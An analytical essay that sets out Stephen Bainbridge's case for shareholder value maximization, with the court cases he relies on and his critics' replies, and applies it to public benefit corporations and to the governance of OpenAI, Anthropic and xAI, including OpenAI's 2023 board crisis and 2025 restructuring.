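# Stephen Bainbridge's Defense of Shareholder Value and the Mission-Driven Structures of AI Companies

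## Bainbridge's case that corporations must maximize shareholder value

Stephen Bainbridge is a professor of corporate law at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *The Profit Motive* (February 2023) he defends shareholder value maximization, the rule that directors must run a business corporation to increase its long-run value to shareholders. He holds that American law already imposes this rule and that it should. The argument bears on OpenAI and Anthropic, AI developers whose founders built them so that a mission can override investors' returns. The book came out nine months before OpenAI's board crisis, so applying its argument to AI companies is an inference.

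A corporation is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts and owe debts in its own name. Shareholders put in money and receive shares. If the company fails, they can lose no more than they paid for the shares, a protection called limited liability. Employees, suppliers and lenders are owed what their contracts promise, and shareholders keep whatever remains after those claims are paid. The shareholders elect a board of directors, which runs the business and appoints its executives. The directors owe legal duties of care and loyalty, called fiduciary duties, when they use that power. "Business corporation" here means the ordinary for-profit kind. Most large American ones incorporate in Delaware, so that state's courts have unusual influence.

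Bainbridge and his opponents disagree about whom directors must serve when the interests of shareholders and other groups conflict. In his introduction, Bainbridge grants that treating employees well often makes a firm more profitable, so directors don't have to choose between the two groups. But in what he calls a true zero-sum decision, where one group gains only what another loses, he writes that the law requires directors to prefer the shareholders. His opponents favor stakeholder capitalism, the view that directors should also serve employees, customers and communities, even at shareholders' expense.

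### Three lawsuits

The oldest of the book's three main cases is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Bainbridge retells it in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (2023), an article that draws on the book. Ford Motor earned almost $60 million on sales of $207 million in its 1916 fiscal year. Henry Ford owned about 58 percent of the stock and dominated the board. Brothers John and Horace Dodge owned 5 percent each, and since 1913 they had been using their Ford dividends to finance a rival car company. After October 1915 Ford Motor stopped paying its large special dividends. By the following summer it held over $52 million in cash, which Henry Ford meant to spend on cutting car prices and building an enormous plant at River Rouge, Michigan. The Dodges sued to make the company pay a dividend and to stop the plant.

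Ford had a good commercial defense. His price cuts had brought in so many buyers that total profits rose, and his five-dollar daily wage had cut annual staff turnover from over 400 percent to 15 percent in about a year. He testified instead that he wanted to do as much good as possible for everyone, "and incidentally to make money." Bainbridge thinks the court would likely have approved if Ford had made the commercial argument.

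The court accepted Ford's account of his aims. It held that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit ..." and that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not change it. It therefore upheld the order to pay a dividend. But it refused to block the River Rouge plant because "judges are not business experts." It also said a company could build a hospital for its workers, which it distinguished from a general plan to benefit mankind at other people's expense.

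Defenders of corporate giving often cite *A.P. Smith Manufacturing Co. v. Barlow* (1953). A New Jersey maker of valves and fire hydrants gave $1,500 to Princeton University. Some shareholders questioned the gift, so the company asked the courts to declare it lawful, and the New Jersey Supreme Court did. The court applied state statutes that allowed such donations, even though the company was founded before they were passed. It also found the gift proper under judge-made law, since the directors could reasonably believe that it would advance the company's interests along with the public's. Bainbridge calls the suit a collusive test case, meaning that both sides wanted a ruling, and he separates its holdings from its dicta (remarks the court did not need for its result). Even at face value, the decision is consistent with *Dodge*, because a small gift with a plausible return to the company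 is much more like the workers' hospital than Ford's plan for mankind.

In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs complained that the baseball club was losing revenue because it would not install lights and play at night. Philip Wrigley, who controlled the club, allegedly regarded baseball as a daytime sport and worried about the neighborhood around the ballpark. The Illinois appellate court ruled against the shareholder. According to H2O's summary of the case, it held that a court will not second-guess the board unless there is fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The Cubs installed lights in 1988, after threats from television broadcasters among others, according to Marketplace's *The Price of Profits* (2016). Shlensky may well have been right that night games would have been good for business, but a shareholder cannot ask a judge to correct a board's commercial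 mistakes.

In a 2023 review of *The Profit Motive*, Joseph Coletti attributes Ford's loss and Wrigley's win to what each man said: Ford put others ahead of his shareholders, while Wrigley called care for the community the best way to care for the business. Bainbridge gives Wrigley less credit in his own account of *Shlensky*. He notes that the judges speculated about the board's possible motives and then declared the question beyond their "jurisdiction and ability." On that account, Wrigley won because he had not admitted to putting others ahead of shareholders, and the court would not look for such a motive itself.

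### A binding rule that courts rarely enforce

*Shlensky* rests on the business judgment rule, under which courts do not review board decisions that are honest, informed and disinterested. Bainbridge concedes in the book that very few cases hold directors liable for failing to maximize shareholder value, and the rule explains why. Many scholars conclude that if a board can defend nearly anything by pointing to some future benefit to shareholders, the supposed duty constrains nobody.

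Bainbridge answers that a court that abstains has not ruled on the merits. The business judgment rule stops a judge from applying the duty to maximize shareholder value, but the duty still exists. He teaches this by comparing the rule to the hard shell of a Tootsie Pop lollipop, which keeps you from eating the chewy center even though the center is still there. He adds that the room this leaves for directors to stray is an unintended consequence of giving boards so much authority, not the rule's purpose.

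In *Making Sense of the Business Roundtable's Reversal on Corporate Purpose* (2021), Bainbridge agrees with one of his critics, Jeffrey Lipshaw, that courts will dismiss at the outset the vast majority of suits to enforce the duty. He also prefers to call shareholder wealth maximization a "norm," because a norm can influence behavior even where the law does not compel it. This seems right, though it means that much of the rule's force comes from what directors believe about their job rather than from the courts.

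Courts do intervene when directors admit that they are not running a company for shareholders' profit. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), eBay owned 28.4 percent of the company behind the classified-advertising site craigslist. The two men who controlled craigslist said openly that they ran it to benefit communities, not for shareholders' profit. Chancellor William Chandler of Delaware said he admired their motives but ruled against them, because they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money, and so owed the duties that come with that form. This makes the doctrine awkward for companies with a public mission, since founders who announce that they are sacrificing profit, as Ford did, supply the evidence against themselves, while those who do it quietly will probably never face a judgment.

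### Stout's objection that the rule is not law

The late Lynn Stout, once Bainbridge's colleague at UCLA, urged law professors to stop teaching *Dodge*. She called its famous sentence about profit an offhand remark in an old case, and she thought it no longer reflected modern law.

Bainbridge has the stronger argument on whether the court's statement of corporate purpose was an offhand remark. To order a dividend, the Michigan court had to find that the board had abused its discretion, and it found abuse because Ford was running the company mainly for the benefit of people other than its shareholders. Without the statement of purpose, the order has no legal basis. Bainbridge answers the objection that the case is old by noting that the Michigan Supreme Court repeated the principle in 2022.

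The case is harder to make in Delaware, where Bainbridge relies on *eBay* and two decisions from 1986. In *Katz v. Oak Industries*, a bondholder complained that a refinancing helped shareholders at bondholders' expense. The court said that directors must attempt, within the law, to maximize stockholders' long-run interests, and may sometimes do so at other groups' expense. In *Revlon*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that once a board has put the company up for sale, it must get shareholders the best price. Stout treated *Revlon* as a narrow exception. Bainbridge borrows a reply from the law professor David Yosifon, that a duty to maximize when the firm is for sale does not imply freedom from that duty at other times. That is true, but a duty during a sale does not imply a duty at other times either. Another line in *Revlon* is more useful to Bainbridge because it lets directors consider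 other groups only where "rationally related benefits" flow to stockholders.

These cases support the principle more firmly than they support any penalty for breaking it. The bondholder in *Oak Industries* lost, so the court explained what directors may do for shareholders but did not punish anyone for doing too little. In both *Dodge* and *eBay*, minority shareholders sued the people who controlled the company, and some scholars read *Dodge* as a case about that conflict. Bainbridge answers that neither Revlon nor Oak had a controlling shareholder and that Chandler did not limit his reasoning to closely held firms.

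Stout also observed that corporate charters almost never mention maximizing shareholder value. Bainbridge replies that nobody bothers to write down a default rule. But charters would also omit it if the law left the choice to boards, so the point doesn't help either side much. He has a better answer on the statutes in thirty states that let directors consider employees, customers and communities, which is that they allow this but don't require it. Legislatures passed most of them to help managers resist takeovers, barely more than thirty court decisions have ever cited them, and Delaware has none.

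Yosifon offers the most persuasive support for Bainbridge, because he would like to replace shareholder value maximization with stakeholder capitalism but still concludes that Delaware law requires directors to put shareholders first. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, accused scholars who deny this of pretending. Robert Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation for the Benefit of its Stockholders*, also treats the question as long settled. Bainbridge's position looks sound as a description of what Delaware judges think the law is. Stout's side still has a practical point, which is that a careful board can do a great deal for people other than shareholders without ever having to test the rule.

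### Why he thinks the rule is a good one

In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, dropped its earlier view that corporations exist primarily for their shareholders and promised to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well. Bainbridge says this statement was his main reason for writing the book. He argues against it by quoting the Roundtable's own 1997 warning that a duty to balance these groups would leave a board with "no criterion for resolving conflicts" between them.

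In the book's conclusion, Bainbridge develops that warning into two difficulties. He argues that nobody has an objective and quantifiable set of measures for trading one group's interests against another's, and he expects the problem to prove intractable. Even with such measures, he argues, managers would lack the time and reasoning power to weigh the huge number of factors involved. His third argument concerns accountability. In a New York Times op-ed, he wrote that "managers who are responsible for everyone are responsible to no one," and gave the example of a company deciding whether to close an obsolete plant.

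Suppose that closing the plant would gain shareholders $40 million and cost its workers $60 million in lost earnings. A board that must maximize shareholder value would close it. If the board instead owes a duty to both groups, let *w* be the weight it puts on a dollar of workers' losses relative to a dollar of shareholders' gains. The board should then close the plant if 40 is greater than 60*w*, or when *w* is below two-thirds. No statute or accounting standard fixes *w*, so a board can fulfill its duty by either closing the plant or keeping it open. Directors whose bonuses depend on the share price can set *w* at one-half, calculate a net gain of $10 million, and close it. Directors who want to avoid the town's anger can weigh the two groups equally, calculate a net loss of $20 million, and keep it open. In Bainbridge's own version, the work moves to a modern plant whose new employees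 gain, so the board must also choose a weight for their gains.

A clear answer is not necessarily a good one, since with these numbers the shareholder rule closes a plant whose closure costs people more than it earns. The business judgment rule also already lets a board keep the plant open if it mentions morale or reputation, so the clarity Bainbridge wants must come mainly from directors who accept the standard and investors who can see whether financial results improved, rather than from lawsuits. Under the shareholder standard, shareholders can still hold a disappointing return against a board at the next election, whereas a board that answers to several groups can always say it was serving one of the others.

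### Director primacy and team production

Bainbridge calls his theory director primacy. Under it, the board rather than the shareholders holds the power to decide, but it must use that power to serve shareholder value. *The New Corporate Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008) bases the board's power on Delaware's corporation statute, which places a company's business and affairs under the direction of its board. Bainbridge objects that the common phrase "shareholder primacy" conflates the claim that companies must serve shareholder value, which he accepts, with the separate claim that shareholders have ultimate control. *Reshaping the Playing Field* (2008) adds that even shareholders' vote for directors gives them less power than it seems to, because in practice the existing board nominates the next one and usually faces no rival slate.

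The main rival theory also starts from a powerful board. In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999), Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout treat a company's output as the joint product of a team that includes shareholders, employees and lenders. Members put in effort and money that they cannot easily take elsewhere, and no contract written in advance can divide the proceeds fairly. So the members all hand control to a board. Blair and Stout call the board a "mediating hierarchy" and liken its directors more to trustees than to agents of the shareholders.

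Both theories predict independent boards and deferential courts, so the business judgment rule doesn't show which one is right. *Team Production Revisited* (2021) finds that the team model still describes corporate law well, despite two decades of growing shareholder power. The theories differ over the obsolete plant. Blair and Stout think the board's job is to split gains and losses between workers and investors. Bainbridge's accountability argument counts against this view, since a mediator with no fixed standard can favor anyone, including itself. But directors are hard to remove under his theory too. He provides a standard for judging them that Blair and Stout lack, but no stronger means of enforcing it.

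### Harm to outsiders

Bainbridge acknowledges that corporations push costs onto other people, and he blames limited liability for much of it. In an example from his introduction, a company borrows $2,000 from a bank and must choose between two investments. The safe one returns $3,000, $2,000 or $1,000, with chances of 10, 80 and 10 percent. The risky one returns $5,000, $2,000 or nothing, with chances of 20, 60 and 20 percent. If we ignore interest, the bank can expect to get back $1,900 from the safe investment and $1,600 from the risky one. The shareholders, who keep whatever exceeds $2,000, can expect $100 from the safe investment and $600 from the risky one. They will therefore prefer the risky investment, although $300 of their extra $500 comes at the bank's expense.

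A bank can anticipate this risk and write protections into the loan. In *Much Ado About Little*, Bainbridge argues that creditors are better placed than shareholders to protect themselves, so directors need not owe them a special duty when a company nears insolvency. People who live downstream of a factory, by contrast, have no contract in which to negotiate such protections. As a child, Bainbridge lived near the Nashua River in Massachusetts, where textile and paper mills dumped their waste and left people downriver to bear the harm.

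Bainbridge would have society restrain corporate power from outside, without changing what corporations are for, as he argued at length in a 2020 article. The duty he defends is to maximize value *within the law*. He argues that directors who cause a company to break the law should face liability under the criminal or civil statute in question, but he would not let shareholders sue them for breach of fiduciary duty over acts that are wrong only because a statute forbids them. This approach relies heavily on legislators, because directors following his rule should go ahead with a harmful act if it is profitable even in the long run and no law yet forbids it.

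In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales challenge Milton Friedman's 1970 argument that companies should make money and let individuals spend it on good causes. They reply that this works only if individuals can undo a harm about as cheaply as the company could have avoided it, which individuals often cannot. Suppose a mill dumps waste in a river, and cleaning the water costs many times what the mill saved. A larger dividend does little to make up for the damage to shareholders who care about the river. They would rather earn less and keep it clean, so a board that maximizes the share price is not serving them. Hart and Zingales propose that companies let shareholders vote on what they want.

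Bainbridge's premises suggest a reply to Hart and Zingales, though this is an inference and he is not on record as making it. In their account directors still work for shareholders, so their argument does not support a duty to anyone else. It also brings back the problem of measurement. Shareholders disagree about which harms matter and how much, and a board that guesses at their wishes regains the discretion that a single measure took away. Voting would remove the guesswork, but it would move decisions from the board to the shareholders, which conflicts with director primacy. The reply is weakest for a company with few shareholders who agree about what they would give up. They can settle the matter before anyone invests by choosing a legal form that allows for it, such as the benefit corporation, to which Bainbridge devotes a chapter.

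## Benefit corporations as a legal exception to the rule

Founders who want to give up some profit for another cause can avoid the rule in *Dodge* by choosing a different legal form. A public benefit corporation (PBC) sells shares and limits its investors' liability like any other business corporation, but its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's commercial arm.

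In *What about the Benefit Corporation?* (2023), a chapter of his book, Bainbridge counts 35 states that have adopted public benefit corporation (PBC) statutes since 2010. The statutes give for-profit businesses a lawful way to practice stakeholder capitalism. He thinks they could relieve the growing pressure on ordinary corporations, because activists can now pursue their social goals through PBCs and still make money. He also treats the statutes as evidence that *Dodge* is the general rule. If it were not, he argues, boards could already pursue public benefits without breaching their duties, and nobody would need a PBC.

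He therefore treats the PBC as a permitted alternative, and a company that openly chooses it does not break the rule he defends. He later took a similar approach to Delaware's Senate Bill 21, which changed the rules for deals in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest. While the legislature was considering the bill in March 2025, Bainbridge, Eric Talley and Jeffrey Gordon proposed that the new rules cover only companies that opted in. The bill did not deal with corporate purpose, so the proposal is only modest evidence of how he regards PBCs.

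There is little sign yet of the relief he hoped for. The Business Roundtable made its promise to stakeholders in 2019, nine years after the first PBC statute. NYU Law (2026) finds that new legislation on benefit companies has slowed over the past five years, and that it is not yet clear whether the market is saturated or legislators and businesses have lost interest.

### What Delaware's statute requires

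OpenAI and Anthropic both chose Delaware's version of the benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the company's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The Code's examples include artistic, religious and technological effects, so almost any cause qualifies.

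Directors must then run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The Code does not specify how much weight each gets or how to value the benefit. Take again the obsolete plant whose closure would gain shareholders $40 million and cost workers $60 million, and suppose that the plant pollutes and that the charter names cleaner air as the company's benefit. If *w* is the weight on a dollar of workers' losses and *b* is the value in millions of dollars that the board puts on the cleaner air, closing makes sense when 40 + *b* is greater than 60*w*. A board that weighs workers and shareholders equally should therefore close the plant only if it values the cleaner air at more than $20 million.

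Under the statute, directors of a benefit corporation satisfy their fiduciary duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." This statutory standard is close to the business judgment rule. The same section provides that the public benefit provisions give directors no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. TIME accordingly found no obvious way for the public to sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting its mission.

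At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, then reports the facts and assesses how well the company met the objectives. The Code does not require an outside audit, and the company need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

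Stockholders who think the board has failed to balance these interests can sue only if they own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares. If the PBC's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. In an ordinary corporation, as H2O points out, the law sets no minimum holding for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf. Plaintiffs would need $2 billion of stock in a private PBC worth $100 billion, but only $2 million if the same company were listed. A stock market listing, often seen as a threat to a company's mission, therefore makes it easier for investors to sue over that mission.

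Delaware has made it much easier for an ordinary corporation to become a PBC. It first required the approval of 90 percent of the stockholders. The original act also provided appraisal rights, which let objecting stockholders have a court value their shares and make the company pay them out. The current Code contains neither protection, and a corporation can now convert through an ordinary charter amendment, which needs a board resolution and approval by a majority of the outstanding shares.

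The Code has no separate rule for dropping PBC status. General corporation law applies to PBCs except where the subchapter differs, so the same ordinary amendment should be enough. Founders who want a stronger commitment can set a higher vote requirement in the charter.

### Bainbridge's objections inside the form

Bainbridge's practical objections to stakeholder capitalism still apply to a PBC's board, since the statute provides no objective way to trade one group's interests against another's. The standards in the biennial statement measure progress toward the public benefit but don't determine how much profit that progress is worth. Michael Dorff, who wrote a 2024 book on PBCs, examined the securities filings of several listed PBCs and found that none gave meaningful details on how its board meant to balance these interests.

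The form changes what investors agree to. Stock certificates must state conspicuously that the company is a public benefit corporation, so a buyer could hardly complain, as eBay did about craigslist, that the directors have a purpose besides profit. But the investors' consent does not make the directors easier to judge. An investor may reasonably accept that drawback for a cause she cares about, and Bainbridge's chapter describes a lawful way to do so. His accountability argument gives her a reason to ask first who will choose the directors.

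### Whether the statutes prove the rule

Thomas Joo, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argues in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?* (2025) that benefit corporation statutes are redundant because ordinary boards already have the freedom the statutes are meant to give them. His best example is *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991). The oil company Occidental Petroleum decided to spend $50 million on a museum for the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer, and pledged another $35 million for running costs. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling that the business judgment rule protected the decision. It did not require proof that the museum would benefit shareholders, and it accepted the company's claims of goodwill.

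Joo also reads *eBay* more narrowly than Bainbridge does. Craigslist's controllers had adopted a "poison pill," a defensive measure that restricted eBay's ability to buy more shares or sell its stake. Courts review such defenses more strictly than ordinary business decisions, and Joo argues that the judge could have struck this one down without discussing corporate purpose. He describes what remains as "a duty not to admit intent to abandon shareholder enrichment."

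Bainbridge doubts that the benefit form changes much in practice, though his evidence comes from California's statute rather than Delaware's. The clothing company Patagonia began giving 1 percent of its revenue to environmental groups in 1985, decades before it became a benefit corporation. Its charter now lists a just and supportive workplace among its public benefits. In June 2024 it gave ninety remote customer-service workers 72 hours to choose between relocating and leaving with severance pay, and those workers had no right to sue over the charter's promise.

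The usual reply to Joo is that lawyers advise boards as if the rule binds them. Occidental's directors could keep quiet about their motives and talk about goodwill, but founders who publicly put humanity before profit cannot. A careful lawyer would tell such founders to use a PBC even if she thought Joo was probably right, because adding a clause to the charter costs much less than a lawsuit. B Lab, the nonprofit that drafted the model law for benefit corporations, promoted it by arguing that existing law forced companies to put profit first.

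This reply explains why the statutes exist, but it also weakens Bainbridge's inference from them. If cautious lawyers would want a PBC statute whether or not the rule is real, the statute is evidence only that they feared the rule. Delaware's legislators also provided that the PBC subchapter does not affect the law for other corporations, so it does not settle the dispute over *Dodge*.

A PBC would be useful even if *Dodge* were not the law. Ordinary boards could then favor workers or the public, but later boards could stop doing so. A PBC's board must, at least on paper, balance those interests with shareholders', and a founder who wants to bind her successors has reason to value that requirement. So Bainbridge is wrong that the statutes would be unnecessary without *Dodge*, and Joo is wrong that they are redundant. The court decisions are better evidence for Bainbridge's reading of the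 law than the statutes are.

### Director primacy without a single goal

David Yosifon agrees with Bainbridge about what the law requires of ordinary corporations. In *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation* (2025), he argues that the PBC takes Bainbridge's theory of director primacy further than the ordinary corporation does, and he calls the result "advanced director primacy." A PBC's board chooses the means, as an ordinary board does, but it also decides how much each goal counts, and fewer people can challenge it. Yosifon writes that the directors "are instructed to do ethics." When he wrote, fourteen years after the first benefit corporations appeared, no court had published an opinion interpreting their directors' duties.

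He expects these boards to be bolder than ordinary ones, but not necessarily gentler. His example is a PBC that develops AI and has environmental protection as one of its purposes. Its board might decide to build AI quickly because it expects the technology to eventually do so much for the environment, even if the energy needed for training devastates the area nearby. Shareholders of an ordinary company could at least delay or embarrass a board that did this. The PBC's neighbors have no right to sue, and most of its shareholders may not own enough stock to do so.

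Yosifon also uses this freedom to explain why profit-seeking funds invest in PBCs. Directors who worry less about lawsuits may make better business decisions, and a credible mission may attract workers and customers more cheaply. Shareholders could then earn at least as much as they would from an ordinary company, even after the board gives up some profit for the mission. Yosifon offers this as a theory, without data on returns.

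Bainbridge overstates the directors' protection in two places. He describes the threshold for a suit as 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth, but the $2 million alternative is available only to shareholders of listed companies. He also concludes that directors without a conflict of interest are not liable for bad faith in the balancing. The Code's provision applies only to the rules on when a charter may shield directors from damages and when a company may cover their legal costs, and the charter can opt out of it. A court could apparently still find that a board had failed to balance and order it to change course.

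Even with these corrections, Yosifon's account is awkward for Bainbridge, because the PBC keeps the strong board he defends but gives up the single standard for judging that board. Shareholders still elect the directors, unless the company's charter gives that vote to someone else. Directors know that profit-seeking investors who hold the vote can replace a board that sacrifices too much for the mission.

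### xAI's exit and the problem of enforcement

A company can give up benefit corporation status with little trouble, as Elon Musk's AI company xAI did. According to a timeline from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, xAI incorporated in Nevada as an ordinary for-profit company in March 2023. A month later it became a benefit corporation with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment." Nevada law then required it to publish a yearly report on its impact, according to The Decoder. In May 2024 xAI amended its charter again and ended the status.

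Hardly anyone noticed when xAI gave up its benefit corporation status. xAI kept describing itself as a Nevada benefit corporation in its lawsuit against OpenAI, most recently in May 2025, and Fortune (2025) listed it among the AI companies using that form the same month. CNBC first reported the change in August 2025. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* traces the story to filings with Nevada's secretary of state, so the change had been on the public record for over a year by then. A listed company could not give up the status so quietly, because it would have to put the amendment to its shareholders in a public filing.

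Outsiders could not have stopped xAI even if it had announced the change publicly, and Delaware's law would not help them either. Yosifon asks how a board that must balance several interests could justify dropping all but one of them. He leaves the question open, but notes that only shareholders, who stand to gain from the change, could sue over it.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, the law professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026) compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies have done. She concludes that all three settle conflicts between mission and money in favor of money, although DeepMind belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation and the other two use special legal forms. Three companies are too few to show that legal form makes no difference, especially since all three need enormous amounts of capital.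 But her finding that structure alone does not hold a company to its mission is consistent with Delaware's statute, which creates a duty that only investors can enforce.

Lévesque looks for other ways to make the companies keep their commitments, and her announcement of the study, *Coming Soon* (2026), mentions shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies. More disclosure would help. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that it is hard to know how well a company is run when it has to publish so little. But securities law mainly protects investors from false or misleading statements, so a company that openly tells them it will put profit first is much less likely to be punished than one that lies about its mission.

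## OpenAI's nonprofit control, capped profits and conversion

OpenAI adopted the benefit corporation form in October 2025, ten years after its founders set it up as a nonprofit. Bainbridge does not appear to have commented publicly on OpenAI or the governance of AI companies.

### The capped-profit entity

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders and may not distribute its profits. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, reproduced in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, provides that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person." It also irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to research on safe AI.

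Since a nonprofit cannot sell shares, OpenAI had to rely on donations, which fell far short of the cost of large-scale computing. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and give staff a financial stake. This capped-profit entity was first a limited partnership and later a limited liability company (LLC), and the nonprofit's board controlled it throughout. According to the blog Transformative Private Law, the board acted as general partner, the party that runs a limited partnership, and appointed its own members. Investors therefore could not vote the board out.

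The operating agreement, the contract between the company and its investors, put OpenAI's mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit and included a warning that the company might never make one. It also capped what investors could earn. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million stake could return at most $1 billion. The investor would keep everything up to that amount, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

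The finance columnist Matt Levine, quoted by Simon Willison, imagined OpenAI's board sending the investors a check for their capped return, saying goodbye, and going back to running the company for humanity. In this scenario, the investors complain but have "no legal recourse" because they accepted those terms.

None of this breaks the rule that Bainbridge defends. *Dodge* concerns business corporations, and a nonprofit has no shareholders whose wealth its directors could maximize. Delaware's partnership and LLC laws let the parties reduce or remove fiduciary duties by contract, though they must still deal with each other in good faith. Unlike eBay at craigslist, OpenAI's investors had signed an agreement that put the mission first.

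Bainbridge argues that managers who are accountable to everyone are accountable to no one, and this objection is harder for OpenAI to meet. Shareholders of a business corporation have a financial reason to watch the board and can vote against it. Under OpenAI's cap, the largest gains belonged to the nonprofit, which has no owners. It was supposed to benefit humanity in general, who could neither vote nor sue. According to ProMarket, usually only state attorneys general can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors.

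### The crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and one of its founders. It said he had not been consistently candid with the directors but gave few details. Confino (2023) stressed in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the board did not need the consent of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion, yet its chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard the news only a few minutes before Altman did, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*.

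Like OpenAI's board, the board of an ordinary corporation can fire its chief executive without asking investors, and Bainbridge defends that authority in his theory of director primacy. But an ordinary corporation's shareholders can replace the directors at the next election, which OpenAI's investors could not do.

Microsoft and OpenAI's employees had other kinds of leverage. Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power, and it offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. By November 20, most of the roughly 700 employees had signed a letter demanding that Altman return and the directors resign, and threatening to leave for Microsoft. According to LegalTech News (2024), over 90 percent joined the revolt, including Mira Murati, whom the board had just appointed interim chief executive. The board had the right to fire Altman, but it couldn't make anyone stay, and OpenAI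 could do little for its mission without its researchers. Altman was back within five days, and three of the directors who had sought his removal resigned, according to Digital Planet.

*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* points out that the employees also stood to profit from a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion, and that their letter might have meant more if they had not. OpenAI had offered staff a share of the profits to compete for talent, which gave hundreds of people a personal reason to oppose a board that put the company's value at risk.

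Bainbridge's argument suggests that the trouble over Altman's firing arose because OpenAI's board answered to no owner. Outsiders could not tell whether the firing was good for humanity, and the directors hardly tried to explain it. *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) offers some support for this view. Witnesses in a later trial blamed the firing on bad legal advice, but the experts Atkins cites thought poor governance was a more likely cause. However, companies with shareholders are often poorly governed too, so the episode does not show that the lack of owners was to blame.

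The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025) puts more weight on who held power. It describes Microsoft as a powerful "investor-supplier" and the staff as irreplaceable, and credits both with reinstating Altman. It treats the outcome as a sign of "amoral drift," a company's slide from its social mission toward profit, and suggests that OpenAI may already have moved far from its original commitments. The analysis rests heavily on this one episode. Employees may also have thought that the board was wrong, in which case their victory is weaker evidence of a drift toward profit.

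Still, the balance of power explains the result better than the lack of accountability does. Most of the directors who fired Altman lost their seats in less than a week, far faster than any shareholder election could have removed them. They turned out to be accountable to the people whose labor and money the company needed, rather than to those it was meant to benefit. A duty to maximize shareholder value would not have protected them, since employees can walk out of any company, but it would have given outsiders a better way to judge the decision. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, see the crisis as showing the promise and limits of nonprofit control. That seems fair, since the board could remove a chief executive whom investors wanted to keep but could not make the removal last.

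### Why OpenAI converted, and what critics feared

According to Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, the new board concluded that OpenAI's mission required far more capital than donations could provide and began converting the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that the nonprofit form had made it hard to raise money and pay employees in equity.

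Gad Weiss, a fellow at NYU Law, made a broader case for conversion on the Lawfare podcast. He argued that if investors devise a structure that gets OpenAI capital and talent on better terms, it will compete better and may build advanced AI that it could not have built otherwise. That could benefit society as well as investors. The argument depends on OpenAI being a better developer than whoever would otherwise take the lead. It also applies to any mission guardian, meaning a person or body that investors did not choose and that can override them for the mission's sake. Such a guardian can refuse the investors' terms but has no capital or engineers of its own to offer instead.

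OpenAI's original conversion plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. In April 2025 a group of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. They argued that the nonprofit's legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits humanity. Building AGI is not itself the purpose. If they are right, a plan that helps OpenAI build AGI faster does not serve the nonprofit's purpose unless it also makes AGI more likely to benefit humanity.

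In May 2025 OpenAI reversed itself and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It credited "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* interprets that phrase as a euphemism for a much harsher private confrontation.

Nonprofit control did not satisfy the critics. Even if the nonprofit appointed the new company's directors, those directors would have the duties of a benefit corporation's board, which must balance the mission against shareholders' returns. In a follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain objected that OpenAI could lose its legally enforceable obligation to put the mission above everything else. The group also thought older safeguards were at risk, including the profit cap, the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI, and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-minded rival that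 came close to building AGI first.

### The October 2025 settlement

The attorneys general allowed the conversion after OpenAI made 20 concessions. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still contrary to the charitable mission. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC. It alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can veto major transactions. Its Safety and Security Committee can block company actions that bear on safety, including model releases.

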